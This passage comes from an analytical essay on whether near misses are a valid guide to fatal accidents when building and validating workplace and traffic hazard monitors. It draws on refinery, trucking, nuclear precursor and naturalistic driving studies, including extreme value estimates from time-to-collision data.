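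Other signs at Texas City were bad. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the federal investigation report, records earlier incidents of tower overfilling. A 2002 study warned of a major incident at the site, and a 2003 audit called the condition of its infrastructure and assets "poor". Process safety declined further in 2004, and a list of key risks for 2005 included the phrase "Texas City kills someone". The board's findings, which Manuele quotes, add that BP sought to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that 23 workers had already died at the refinery over 30 years. Cost had also discouraged officials from replacing the drum with a flare, which burns off what escapes. Investigators thought a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it far less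 severe.

Texas City is strong evidence against judging process safety by injury counts, but much weaker evidence against using near misses. An overfilled tower that doesn't explode is a process safety near miss, so a log of near misses would have included the relevant hazard. The log might still have left out much of what made the final overfill so deadly. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the people who died were in or near trailers close to the drum. The trailers had no effect on *D*, the chance that the tower would overfill, but they greatly raised *E*, the chance that an overfill would kill.

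Manuele also cites the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where 11 people died in 2010 while its operators were celebrating their injury rates. Cases like this and the shuttle losses can't show how often workplaces with good injury rates avoid disasters. A fair test would compare many workplaces. ISHN's *Getting serious about preventing fatalities* cites a 2007 study by the research institute RAND that did so and found no apparent relationship between reported injury rates and deaths.

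### Truck crashes of different kinds

In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, the truck safety researcher Ronald Knipling makes this argument about road crashes. He says that crashes differ "horizontally", between types of equal severity, and "vertically", between levels of severity. He illustrates the horizontal differences with a national study of truck crashes that killed or injured someone. A sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of 19% of the crashes in which the truck left the road, but of 1% or less of rear-end crashes and sideswipes. A driver's failure to notice the danger was the immediate cause of 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 14% of the crashes in which the truck left the road.

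The vertical differences come from US records of large trucks in 2012:

| Characteristic | Damage-only crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Between 6 pm and 6 am | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| On a two-way road with no divider | 32.7% | 53.0% |
| Related to a junction but outside it | 22.9% | 5.5% |
| Head-on, after a car crossed the centre | 0.2% | 17.7% |
| Involving a pedestrian or cyclist | under 0.1% | 9.1% |

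Some of these rows would cause a builder much more trouble than others. In the first row, the ratio of fatal to damage-only crashes is about two and a half times as high at night as by day. A builder could correct for that by giving night events more weight. For head-on crashes after a car crossed the centre, the ratio is about a hundred times as high as for all other crashes. Each such event in the records would need an enormous weight, and any conclusion would rest on a handful of cases.

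Knipling thinks near-crashes differ from fatal crashes even more than these real crashes do, because researchers define near-crashes by what the driver did and not by any harm. He compares 915 events that instruments recorded in heavy trucks, mostly evasive manoeuvres, with the national study of serious crashes. The truck driver took no avoiding action in 43.8% of the serious crashes but in only 1.5% of the recorded events. Another vehicle came across from the opposite direction in 5.6% of the crashes and 0.4% of the events (about four). A sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of 3.8% of the crashes but only one event. A sleeping driver doesn't brake, so the instruments have no manoeuvre to record. In one study the rate of recorded events was lowest just before dawn, when crashes caused by sleeping drivers are most common.

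Knipling interprets the 100-Car study, a well-known American comparison of near-crashes and crashes, in the same way. He rejects mixed collections of near-crashes but accepts some narrower uses. For example, hard braking in traffic may be a reasonable stand-in for rear-end collisions in traffic. For broader purposes, he recommends that researchers first choose a target group of serious crashes, then select and weight near-crashes until the two groups match in type, time and place.

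### Whether deeper causes are still shared

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept nearly all of these figures. Darkness, an undivided road and an oncoming car are immediate circumstances, and the hypothesis may still hold for the underlying causes. If a haulage company sets impossible delivery times, some of its drivers might brake hard in afternoon traffic and others might fall asleep at night. Knipling's tables would classify the two events differently, even though the delivery times caused both.

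Manuele's own writing supports this reply. He quotes the psychologist James Reason on "latent conditions", such as poor design, gaps in supervision and maintenance failures, which closely resemble Gnoni and Saleh's accident pathogens. He also describes a death from toxic gas. Managers had refused to replace a failing alarm system and had cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air. One day the alarm failed and gas built up. The same decisions would have led to many untested entries on days when there was no gas, which are near misses with the same organisational causes as the death. At Texas City, too, investigators listed tired operators, inadequate training, thin staffing and faulty instruments, none of which occur only in disasters.

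Injury statistics also offer some support. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested the triangle on records from more than 25,000 establishments. According to an interview in ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the triangle exists in mining, but not under every definition of severity. When the researchers graded injuries by days lost, the effect weakened steadily as injuries became milder. Near misses involve no lost days, so they are probably a still weaker guide to deaths. The researchers left the question of common causes to future work.

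The reply has limits. If a car crosses the centre line into a truck, the trucking company is unlikely to have caused the crash. According to Knipling, the other motorist was at fault in 54% of the least severe injury crashes between trucks and other vehicles in the national study, and in 77% of the fatal ones. A company's own near misses can therefore explain less about the more severe crashes. Organisational causes also raise the problem of broad codes again, since investigators could find cost pressure at almost any refinery, even one that has never had an explosion.

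Severe injuries happen in different work from minor ones, which shows that a typical log has the wrong mixture of events. It doesn't show that a fatal fall has different causes from a fall that left the victim unhurt. To show that, the critics would have to investigate both kinds of fall equally thoroughly. Defenders would have to show that the organisational causes they find in near misses and severe accidents are less common in ordinary operations. They would also need cases where a company removed such a cause in response to its near misses, and severe accidents then declined more than they did elsewhere.

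### When the fatal type is missing from the log

Even if near misses and severe accidents share organisational causes, the builder of a monitor still needs examples of the dangerous event itself, such as a car drifting over the centre line, and the data may contain none. If sleeping drivers were as rare in a test set as in Knipling's 915 events, a set of 1,249 clips, the size of the Japanese taxi set, would contain one or two examples on average, and about a quarter of such sets would contain none. The corrections for escalation and recording can't help in that case, because they only reweight events that are in the log.

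The test score wouldn't reveal the gap either. Suppose a builder tested a monitor on damage-only truck crashes, and it caught everything except head-on crashes after a car crossed the centre. Its recall on that test would be 99.8%, but it would miss more than a sixth of the fatal crashes.

A builder can look for such gaps before collecting any data by listing the ways the work could kill someone, including during maintenance, start-ups and contractors' jobs, and counting the log entries for each. For the 800-pound motor on its platform, the count would probably be zero. The builder would have to stage or simulate that event, or else tell the operator that the monitor doesn't cover it.

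## The case for using only near misses that could have killed

Manuele's exception for high-energy incidents suggests a middle position, which is to keep only the near misses that could easily have killed someone, meaning those with a high escalation probability, *E*. People who take this view agree with the critics that most entries in a typical log have little to do with deaths, but they also agree with defenders of the common cause hypothesis that a harmless fall from a roof can have the same causes as a fatal one. Some industries already sort events this way. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the international association of oil and gas producers, has a supplement devoted to companies' accounts of "high potential" events.

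### How many incidents could have killed

Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, reported a study in which about 80% of the non-serious injuries had little potential to be serious. Seven large companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Maersk, sponsored the study through the safety consultancy BST. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same project. ISHN's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities* credits Krause's group with results that Martin and Black also report, so Krause (2010) and Martin and Black (2015) shouldn't count as independent evidence.

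The companies supplied 1,028 written accounts of injuries and near misses. Raters counted a case as having serious potential if it had killed or seriously injured someone, or if a repeat of the same exposure could "reasonably and realistically" do so. For example, one worker breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park, and another breaks a foot when a forklift drives over it. The two injuries look identical in the official injury log, but only the second had much potential to kill. Using a set of decision rules, the raters agreed on more than 90% of cases. They found serious potential in 21% of all reported cases. Among the non-serious injuries, the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another, so a company can't assume the average applies to its own log.

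Martin and Black also concluded that dangerous and harmless cases have different causes. They compared 55 cases that had serious potential with 35 that didn't. Breakdowns in life-saving programmes, such as the rules for working at height, accounted for 42% of the first group and none of the second. This result is partly circular because life-saving rules cover only dangerous work. Someone who trips in a car park, for example, is unlikely to have broken one.

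The type of work was a useful but incomplete guide to which cases had serious potential. Of 457 cases, 319 did. These included 114 of the 126 cases that involved mobile equipment, boats, suspended loads or heights, and all 47 that involved safeguards such as machine guards and procedures for entering confined spaces. But at least 158 of the 319, about half, belonged to neither group. A builder who filtered a log by type of work alone would miss them.

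The middle position depends on a comparison that this study didn't make. Its dangerous group combined deaths and serious injuries with near misses that could have been serious, so it can't show whether the two have the same causes. The Construction Industry Institute, an American research organisation, did compare them and found the precursors of deaths and severe injuries "indistinguishable" from those of high-energy near misses. This directly supports the middle position, although Wright's railway study showed how easily a broad list of causes can hide differences.

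Martin and Black deliberately left out fires and explosions that killed several people, so their findings don't extend to disasters like Texas City. They also found that 81% of the dangerous exposures occurred during routine tasks, which seems to contradict Manuele's claim that severe injuries cluster in unusual work. But they could both be right. If 95% of all work were routine, for example, the other 5% would account for 19% of the dangerous exposures.

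### Sorting events by energy

Raters agree much less when they have no common rules. Hallowell (2023), in *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model*, describes a survey of 113 safety practitioners for the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned American electric companies. The practitioners judged four invented cases in which a worker 70 feet up has an eight-pound tool and other people are working below:

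| What happens to the tool | Share who saw potential for death or serious injury |
|---|---|
| It has no lanyard, but the worker doesn't drop it | 68% |
| It falls to the ground and misses everyone | 93% |
| A lanyard catches it | 62% |
| A lanyard catches it, and a barrier keeps people out of the area below | 35% |

Hallowell gives the average agreement as 65%, but this seems to be the average share of practitioners who answered yes. Counting the share who gave the more common answer in each case, the average is 72%. The practitioners rated their confidence at 4.6 out of 5 on average, far higher than either level of agreement warranted.

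Hallowell and a team of 20 safety leaders traced much of the disagreement to the question itself. Almost any event could kill someone if the rater is imaginative enough, since even a person who trips on level ground might hit their head. The team decided to consider the most likely outcome instead of the worst one, and to base the answer on physical energy. Their scheme has four questions:

1. Was high energy present? The threshold is 500 foot-pounds, the energy needed to lift 500 pounds by one foot. For a raised object, the user multiplies weight by height. The eight-pound tool at 70 feet has 560 foot-pounds, just enough to qualify. Simple rules cover common hazards. A worker four feet or more above the ground qualifies, as does contact with 50 volts or more.
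2. Was there a high-energy incident? The energy must have escaped control, and it must have touched a worker or come within six feet. If the worker had no clear way out, any distance counts.
3. Did anyone suffer a serious injury?
4. Was a direct control in place? A direct control is a safeguard aimed at that particular source of energy, which works even if someone makes a mistake during the job. Machine guards and fall harnesses qualify, but training, warning signs and ordinary hard hats don't.

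The answers place each event in one of seven classes. Hallowell illustrates five of them with a lineworker 100 feet up a transmission tower:

| What happens | High-energy incident? | Direct control? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker finishes the job with the harness anchored | No | Yes | Success |
| The harness isn't anchored, and someone stops the job | No | No | Exposure |
| Without an anchored harness, the worker stumbles and recovers a foot from the edge | Yes | No | Potential serious injury or fatality |
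| The worker falls and the harness holds | Yes | Yes | Capacity |
| Without an anchored harness, the worker falls and dies | Yes | No | High-energy serious injury or fatality |

The remaining two classes cover low-energy events with and without a serious injury. One employee broke an ankle by stepping on an extension cord at the foot of a staircase, and the pain lasted more than a year. A filter based on energy would have discarded any earlier near miss with that cord.

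A hazard monitor should raise its alarm before the energy escapes, so it would be too strict to keep only the class in the third row, where nothing but luck prevented a serious injury. In one of Hallowell's cases, an excavator's boom came within three feet of a live 12,000-volt line before a colleague alerted the operator. The scheme classes this as an exposure, but a monitor should warn of it. People building monitors also need examples of safe work. Hallowell argues that nobody can build a predictive model from failures alone, because the model has to learn what distinguishes them from safe work.

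By the same definition, a monitor's alarm isn't a direct control if it depends on a person reacting correctly, though an automatic brake might be. So if a driver stops just short of a worker because an alarm sounded, the event still belongs in the filtered log.

The energy threshold is lower than Hallowell's own evidence supports. He states that above 500 foot-pounds, or about 680 joules, the most likely result is death or serious injury. But in his chart of energy and severity, that boundary is 1,500 joules, more than twice as high. Between 500 and 1,500 joules, the most likely result is an injury that needs medical treatment or time off work. The falling tool, at about 760 joules, is in this range. Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high, because it keeps too many events instead of too few, but some of those events would probably not have killed anyone.

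The team eventually agreed on about 95% of classifications. But they had written the rules themselves and refined them on the same 40 cases, so other users may well agree less. Raters can also agree and be wrong, for instance if they all apply too low a threshold.

Other organisations use different criteria. The Campbell Institute's *Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2022) counts a near miss as potentially serious if it could have caused a death or serious injury "if not for certain barriers or countermeasures". A fall stopped by a worker's harness would therefore count, whereas Hallowell's scheme classifies it as capacity. His own team had split evenly over such a case. Two companies using these different definitions would build different data sets from the same events.

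Even with perfect agreement, a problem would remain because a yes-or-no filter counts every event that passes equally. In the invented example of forklift aisles and work at height, both hazards involve high energy. If neither had a direct control, the filter would keep every entry for both, and the log would still have a hundred forklift entries for every entry about work at height.

### Calculating the danger at a nuclear plant

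The NRC avoids this problem by calculating *E* for each event at an American nuclear plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the programme grew out of a review committee's advice in 1978 and the inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Reviewers compare each plant's event reports with a list of serious problems, such as failed safety equipment, and drop about 85% of the reports. For events that need detailed study, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what went wrong, then calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor core.

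Suppose a plant loses offsite power, the electricity it draws from the grid. Only one emergency generator is available, and it has a 0.05 chance of failing. If it does fail, there is a 0.02 chance that the crew won't restore power in time. In the actual event, the generator starts and nobody is hurt. The conditional probability of core damage is still

1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The loss of offsite power has a probability of 1 because it happened. The NRC's threshold is one in a million for a precursor, one in 10,000 for an important event and one in 1,000 for a significant one, so the invented event just qualifies as significant. A real loss of offsite power at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996 scored twice as high. A transformer shorted out during a storm, a breaker then failed to connect an emergency generator, and operators needed 2 hours and 25 minutes to close the breaker.

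The result depends heavily on the model. If the invented plant had a second generator that also failed 5% of the time, independently of the first, the probability would fall to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005. But the two generators might share a weakness, such as contaminated fuel. If that made the second fail in half the cases where the first did, the probability would be 0.0005, ten times higher. A record of the event would not show which figure was right.

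In 2024, plants filed 165 event reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Reviewers dropped 141 and found that nine of the other 24 were precursors. An inspection found a tenth. One of the ten was a loss of offsite power in July at the South Texas 1 reactor, with a probability of four in a million. That is 250 times lower than in the invented case, presumably because the real plant had more backup equipment.

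A cut-off can produce odd results even when it is applied to calculated probabilities. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant cut off part of its offsite power. The NRC put the probability of core damage at six in a million, higher than at South Texas, but didn't count the event as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. For events like these, the agency sets a higher threshold at plants where a specified loss of cooling would be more dangerous.

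The probabilities are more useful as weights. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of offsite power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Weighting all precursors equally would give those two less than 3% of the weight.

Nuclear plants are unusually well suited to this method because engineers know which systems keep a fault from damaging the core and have data on how often those systems fail. But most of the NRC's plant models leave out internal fires and floods, so analysts have to assess those separately. Builders of warehouse monitors have no comparable model. To build one, they would need to know, for example, how often a worker looks up in time when a forklift approaches. Extreme value models are meant to estimate such risks from measurements instead.

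### Rating near-crashes on the road

Road researchers at Virginia Tech have tried a simpler approach, in which trained people rate the severity of each near-crash from video and vehicle data. McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that severity is hard to rate because a near-crash causes no damage or injury to measure. Drivers also often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so a violent manoeuvre doesn't prove that the danger was great.

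Their scale has four levels, from lower severity to critical. Raters consider how fast the road users were approaching each other, the time to collision and the type of conflict. They can raise the rating if the other party was especially heavy or vulnerable, such as a lorry or a pedestrian. In the first trial, three raters judged 76 near-crashes with little guidance, and some of their ratings differed by two levels or more. Agreement improved after the researchers added definitions, reference sheets and training, but the scale still leaves room for judgement.

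Virginia Tech's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (July 2026) applied severity ratings to 2,000 near-crashes from a large American naturalistic driving study, which recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. The researchers compared the near-crashes with crashes, which already had severity ratings, and with samples of ordinary driving to check whether near-crashes at each severity level looked more like dangerous events or normal driving. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to find which features of an event predicted its severity and whether the same features mattered in crashes.

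They concluded that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes in research on high-severity and moderate-severity events. Their analysis goes further than the 2010 comparison from the 100-Car study, *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, by taking the severity of each near-crash into account. But they acknowledge that the substitution still needs work for extreme crashes, which matter most for preventing deaths.

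The top level of the crash scale that McClafferty and Walker describe includes any crash that sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck or sends someone to a doctor. Most such crashes kill nobody, so near-crashes could closely resemble even these crashes and still differ from fatal ones.

### How much data the filter removes

Any filter leaves fewer near misses to test on. Suppose a builder validates a monitor on 1,000 near misses and it catches 80% of them. The margin of error on that recall is about 2.5 percentage points either way. If only 21% of the events pass the filter, as in the multi-company study, 210 remain and the margin grows to about 5.4 points. At 10%, the lowest share at any of the companies, the margin would be about 8 points. The margins would be wider for each separate hazard, such as falls or contact with power lines.

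The builder can avoid part of this loss by filtering only the validation set. A monitor needs many of the same skills, such as recognising a person behind a pallet, whether or not the event could have killed, so the discarded events are still useful for training. In validation, however, many trivial events can hide a failure on the dangerous ones. Weighting each event by its estimated *E* would also distinguish between dangerous events, which filtering treats alike. But if a few events carry most of the weight, as in the nuclear data, the score will depend largely on whether the monitor happens to catch those few.

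## The case for estimating accident risk from near-miss measurements

Hallowell's filter determines which near misses count. Other researchers, mostly in road safety, measure how close two road users came to colliding in each near miss. With thousands of measurements, they can see how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer to a collision, and extend that pattern to the point of contact. They can then estimate how many crashes to expect without waiting for them to happen.

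Counting dangerous events gives *D*, and the pattern of distances gives an estimate of *E*, the escalation probability. Cameras or radar that measure every encounter in view should also keep *R*, the recording probability, roughly constant.

### Measures of closeness

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity used in place of crash counts. The most common is time to collision. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 10 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second, it closes the gap at 5 metres per second and has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers often treat anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

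This simple division works only if both vehicles are moving along the same line. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, review a two-dimensional version for turning and crossing traffic. It predicts the path of each vehicle's outline and finds when the outlines first overlap. The simple version can be off by about 20%, even below 1.5 seconds. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It suits crossing paths, but its value is unknown until the second road user arrives, so a monitor can't use it to warn of that encounter.

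In 1987, the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén arranged traffic encounters in a pyramid. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with undisturbed passages at the bottom, followed by interactions, potential collisions, near-crashes and crashes. Road users move up the pyramid as they get closer to each other. A potential collision becomes a near-crash if someone evades it, and a crash if the evasion fails or nobody attempts one.

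Hydén's pyramid looks like Heinrich's triangle, but its levels are stages of a single process. Every crash has passed through the lower levels, so it is reasonable to ask what fraction of encounters at one level go on to the next. Heinrich instead sorted accidents by how badly people were hurt, which leaves open whether a harmless accident was ever on its way to becoming a disabling one.

### Extending the pattern to contact

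Engineers can calculate that fraction with extreme value theory, which they also use to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record. The calculation for traffic has three steps.

The researcher chooses a threshold, such as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters below it. A threshold that is too lenient lets in ordinary traffic, which may follow a different pattern, while one that is too strict leaves too few encounters to analyse.

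Second, the researcher fits a curve to how far the remaining encounters go past the threshold. The theory shows that, for a wide range of underlying distributions, these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is extreme enough. The chance that a conflict goes at least *y* seconds past the threshold is then

*P*(*y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how far past the threshold a typical conflict goes. The shape ξ determines how the curve behaves at its far end. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), and each equal step towards contact cuts the number of conflicts by the same proportion. If ξ is negative, each step cuts the number by a larger proportion than the last, and it reaches zero σ/|ξ| seconds past the threshold.

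Third, the researcher extends the curve to contact, where the time to collision is zero. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, contact is at *y* = 1.5.

Suppose a junction has 2,000 conflicts a year below 1.5 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. Contact is then 1.5/0.3 = 5 scale units past the threshold. The expected number of crashes a year depends on the shape:

- With shape 0, it is 2,000 × e^(−5) = 2,000 × 0.00674, or about 13.5.
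- With shape −0.1, it is 2,000 × (1 − 0.5)^10 = 2,000 × 0.00098, or about 2.
- With shape −0.2, it is 2,000 × (1 − 1)^5, which is zero.

The three curves differ much less in the range where most of the data lie:

| Time to collision falls below | Shape 0 | Shape −0.1 | Shape −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.2 s | 736 | 697 | 655 |
| 0.9 s | 271 | 215 | 156 |
| 0.5 s | 71 | 35 | 8 |
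| 0 s (contact) | 13.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The highest count is 12% above the lowest at 1.2 seconds, but at contact one curve predicts more than a crash a month and another predicts none at all. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the few closest encounters. If the best-fitting curve has a shape of −0.1, the standard formulas for sampling error give a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 4.6 crashes a year. With 200 conflicts from a study a tenth as long, the range would be roughly 0.1 to 30. Both ranges assume that the curve continues unchanged beyond the closest encounter measured.

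If it does, the curve also provides the weights that a yes-or-no filter lacks. With a shape of −0.1, about one in 1,000 of all the conflicts ends in contact, but the rate rises to about one in 18 among those that come within half a second. A builder validating a monitor could use these rates to give closer encounters more weight.

These are probabilities of any contact, however light. To estimate the probability of a severe accident, the builder has to multiply by the chance that a collision kills or disables someone, which can't be determined from time to collision alone.

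### A comparison with police records

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They used simulated conflicts so that the method would also work for junctions not yet built. They ran two simulators, one in which cars followed fixed rules and one in which a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic imitated human drivers. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, fitted generalised Pareto curves to the conflicts, and compared the predictions with the crashes police recorded from 2021 to 2023.

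The rule-based simulator produced only invalid fits and predictions of zero. For the trained model, the researchers fitted a curve to each of the five runs and averaged the results. All five predictions fell within the 95% range for the true crash rate. At the junction with the most crashes, for example, the prediction was 4.25 crashes a year and the recorded rate was 2.67.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, so the ranges are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges. When the researchers pooled the conflicts from the five runs and fitted one curve per junction, only three predictions were in range. At one junction, the prediction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01 with the same conflicts. At another, the pooled fit had a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale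 of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. That curve ends at a time to collision of about 0.23 seconds, so it gives crashes a probability of zero at a junction where police had recorded two.

The way Liu and colleagues convert probabilities into annual crashes also has problems. They simulated the morning rush hour but scaled the results up to every hour of the year, which should make the predictions too high. Their published formula has no term for the number of conflicts in each period, which should make the predictions too low at a busy junction. These errors may partly cancel, so the agreement with police records is weak evidence that the curve itself is right.

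Counting the crashes in the simulation directly worked far worse. At the junction with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the trained model's simulated crashes implied 47,304 a year, while at some other junctions the model produced none. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model's training data contained few or no crashes. The same model produced fairly realistic conflicts, so realistic conflicts don't guarantee realistic crashes.

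### Learning which gaps are normal

A fixed threshold such as 1.5 seconds is the same in all conditions, but a gap that is comfortable in a slow queue may be alarming on a wet road at speed. Jiao and colleagues developed the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) to account for these differences. It learns how much space road users normally leave in each context and gives a high score to gaps that are unusually small. Training it requires no crash or near-crash data and no labels marking moments as dangerous.

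A neural network receives a description of the context, *X*, which includes the vehicles' speeds, sizes and directions. Some versions add the weather, lighting, road surface, traffic density and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement. From this the network estimates the distribution of gaps that drivers would leave in that context, which the researchers assume to be lognormal, a common bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. If *s* is the actual gap and *S* is a gap drawn from this distribution, the score is

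GSSM(*s*, *X*) = log₁₀( ln 0.5 / ln Pr(*S* > *s* | *X*) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of similar observations in which this gap would have an even chance of being the smallest. For a median gap, Pr(*S* > *s* | *X*) is 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. For a gap smaller than all but 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.999, so the fraction is 0.693/0.0010005, or about 693, and the score is about 2.8. As the gap approaches zero, the score rises without limit.

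The score measures how rare a gap is, not the probability of a crash. If everyone on a road follows too closely, a dangerous gap there will get a low score because it is common. The scores of rare gaps also depend on the lognormal assumption. In a hypothetical case where the median gap is 20 metres and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.4, only 1 gap in 1,000 is as small as 5.8 metres, and a gap of that size scores 2.8. If the standard deviation is really 0.5, about 1 gap in 150 is that small, and the score should be only 2.0.

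A monitor based on GSSM would raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In one version the researchers used 2.52, which corresponds to a gap so small that only about 1 in 480 is smaller. If the network has learned the distribution correctly, the score will be above that threshold for about 7.5 seconds in every hour of ordinary driving near another vehicle. Some of those seconds will be dangerous, but the alarm will probably be false for most of them.

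### How GSSM performed

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on events from SHRP 2, a naturalistic driving study that recorded more than 3,300 cars in six American states. For their main comparison, they used a version trained on lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. The test covered 2,591 crashes and near-crashes, along with 3,777 short periods in which the car was near other road users but in no danger.

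The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90. This figure summarises precision over all possible alarm thresholds, and a perfect monitor would score 1. The best of four older measures scored 0.84. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, the median warning came 2.6 seconds before contact or, in a near-crash, before the closest approach. About 82% of detected events had at least 1.5 seconds of warning. Two of the older measures gave slightly earlier median warnings but were less accurate overall.

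Only 110 of the 2,591 events were crashes, and the published scores pool them with the 2,481 near-crashes. A monitor that detected every near-crash and missed every crash would still have a recall of 96%. The result shows that GSSM can recognise near-crashes after learning only from normal driving, but not how well it recognises crashes.

The 110 crashes are also a small and unusual part of the 1,942 in the original data. The researchers had to leave out events with missing data, events in which the other vehicle was behind the car, and collisions with roadside features such as kerbs. That left 282 crashes and 4,593 near-crashes. The original records didn't identify the other road user involved, so the researchers used a vote among GSSM and the older measures. They dropped an event if too few of the measures showed the same road user becoming more dangerous. This step kept only 39% of the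 remaining crashes, compared with 54% of the near-crashes. In some of the dropped events the radar may have missed the other road user, but in others the measures may have failed to detect the danger. Removing events where the measures failed would make all of them look better than they are.

About 69% of the test events were rear-end conflicts. Only 31 involved a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, and GSSM's false alarms were harder to limit in that group. The researchers treat all collisions as equally important and leave severity to future work.

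In the doctoral thesis *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, Jiao (2026) defends learning from uneventful driving and proposes that encounters that do not end in a crash "provide more information than those that do for learning collision risk". Jiao argues that there is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe encounters, and that the most extreme encounters are statistically related to everyday ones, so a model can extrapolate from everyday encounters to the most extreme.

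The proposition is plausible as a claim about the amount of data. A million ordinary encounters provide a lot of information about how much space people leave and how often they come too close. They can be used to estimate what happens in the final half-second before a collision only if the same pattern continues, and testing that requires crash data.

### Crash-risk models from self-driving cars

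Self-driving cars constantly measure the positions of the objects around them, which is the kind of data this approach needs. According to Salah and colleagues, a 2025 study used such data to estimate crash risk from moment to moment on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (crash occurrence risk), by Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), extended the method to a stretch of Biscayne Boulevard in Miami.

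The researchers divided the street into ten junctions and 18 sections of road, and used 11-second traffic recordings from self-driving cars. For each encounter, their software predicted the vehicles' outlines up to three seconds ahead and kept the lowest time to collision. It did the same for vehicles approaching a kerb or the central divider, a danger that most earlier models left out. The researchers then fitted an extreme value distribution whose parameters depended on factors such as relative speed, distance and lane width. For sites with few encounters, the model also drew on data from the other sites.

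To test the model, the researchers held back 30% of the encounters and checked whether it gave higher risks to the severe ones, defined by cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. For encounters between vehicles on the road sections, the area under the ROC curve was 0.89, so a randomly chosen severe encounter had an 89% chance of receiving a higher risk than a randomly chosen milder one. The lowest result was 0.75, for vehicles approaching kerbs and dividers at junctions.

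This test was fairly easy because the model's inputs include the relative speed and distance at the moment of the lowest time to collision, and time to collision is roughly distance divided by relative speed. The model could therefore do well largely by reconstructing the quantity it was supposed to predict. It also tended to predict too many encounters at the most severe cut-offs and too few at the milder ones, which gives reason to doubt estimates made by extending the curve to contact.

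None of these results involve crashes. The available crash records for Biscayne Boulevard gave locations too imprecisely to match them with near misses. Anis and colleagues therefore describe their output as a measure of the risk of extreme conflicts, and caution against reading it as a prediction of observed crashes. The recordings also come from a collection that deliberately favours unusual and busy moments, so the estimated risks don't apply to average traffic. For now the model may help a city decide which junction to inspect first, but it can't predict how many crashes will happen there.

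### Does risk rise steadily as the gap shrinks?

GSSM rests on the assumption that, in the same context, a smaller gap always means a higher risk of collision. This is hard to dispute if the context includes everything relevant, but GSSM's description of the context leaves out whether the drivers are paying attention. A driver who squeezes into a small gap while merging is usually watching the other car closely, and may be in less danger than a driver who has twice the space but is reading a message. Across a mix of attentive and distracted drivers, risk therefore may not rise steadily as gaps shrink.

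In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), who include all three of the Miami study's authors, express similar doubts about time to collision. They note that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers disagree about which values indicate danger, except when the values are very low. In their view, surrogate measures can rank encounters by severity but can't reliably quantify absolute risk. They add that extreme value theory doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail.

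Their own proposal for predicting crashes has a related weakness. They would add near misses to the training data when a model estimates that the chance of a crash was high. If the model underestimates some kind of danger, the training data will lack the near misses that could have corrected it.

A ranking is still useful to someone building a monitor, who needs to know which of two moments should trigger an alarm. It is less useful for deciding whether the monitor is safe enough, because that requires estimating how many severe accidents the monitor would fail to prevent.

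### Do crashes lie on the same curve as conflicts?

Extending the curve to contact assumes that crashes are simply the closest conflicts. That assumption is reasonable when alert drivers misjudge a gap or brake slightly too late, because a little less braking would turn the near miss into a crash. Such small differences can produce a smooth curve.

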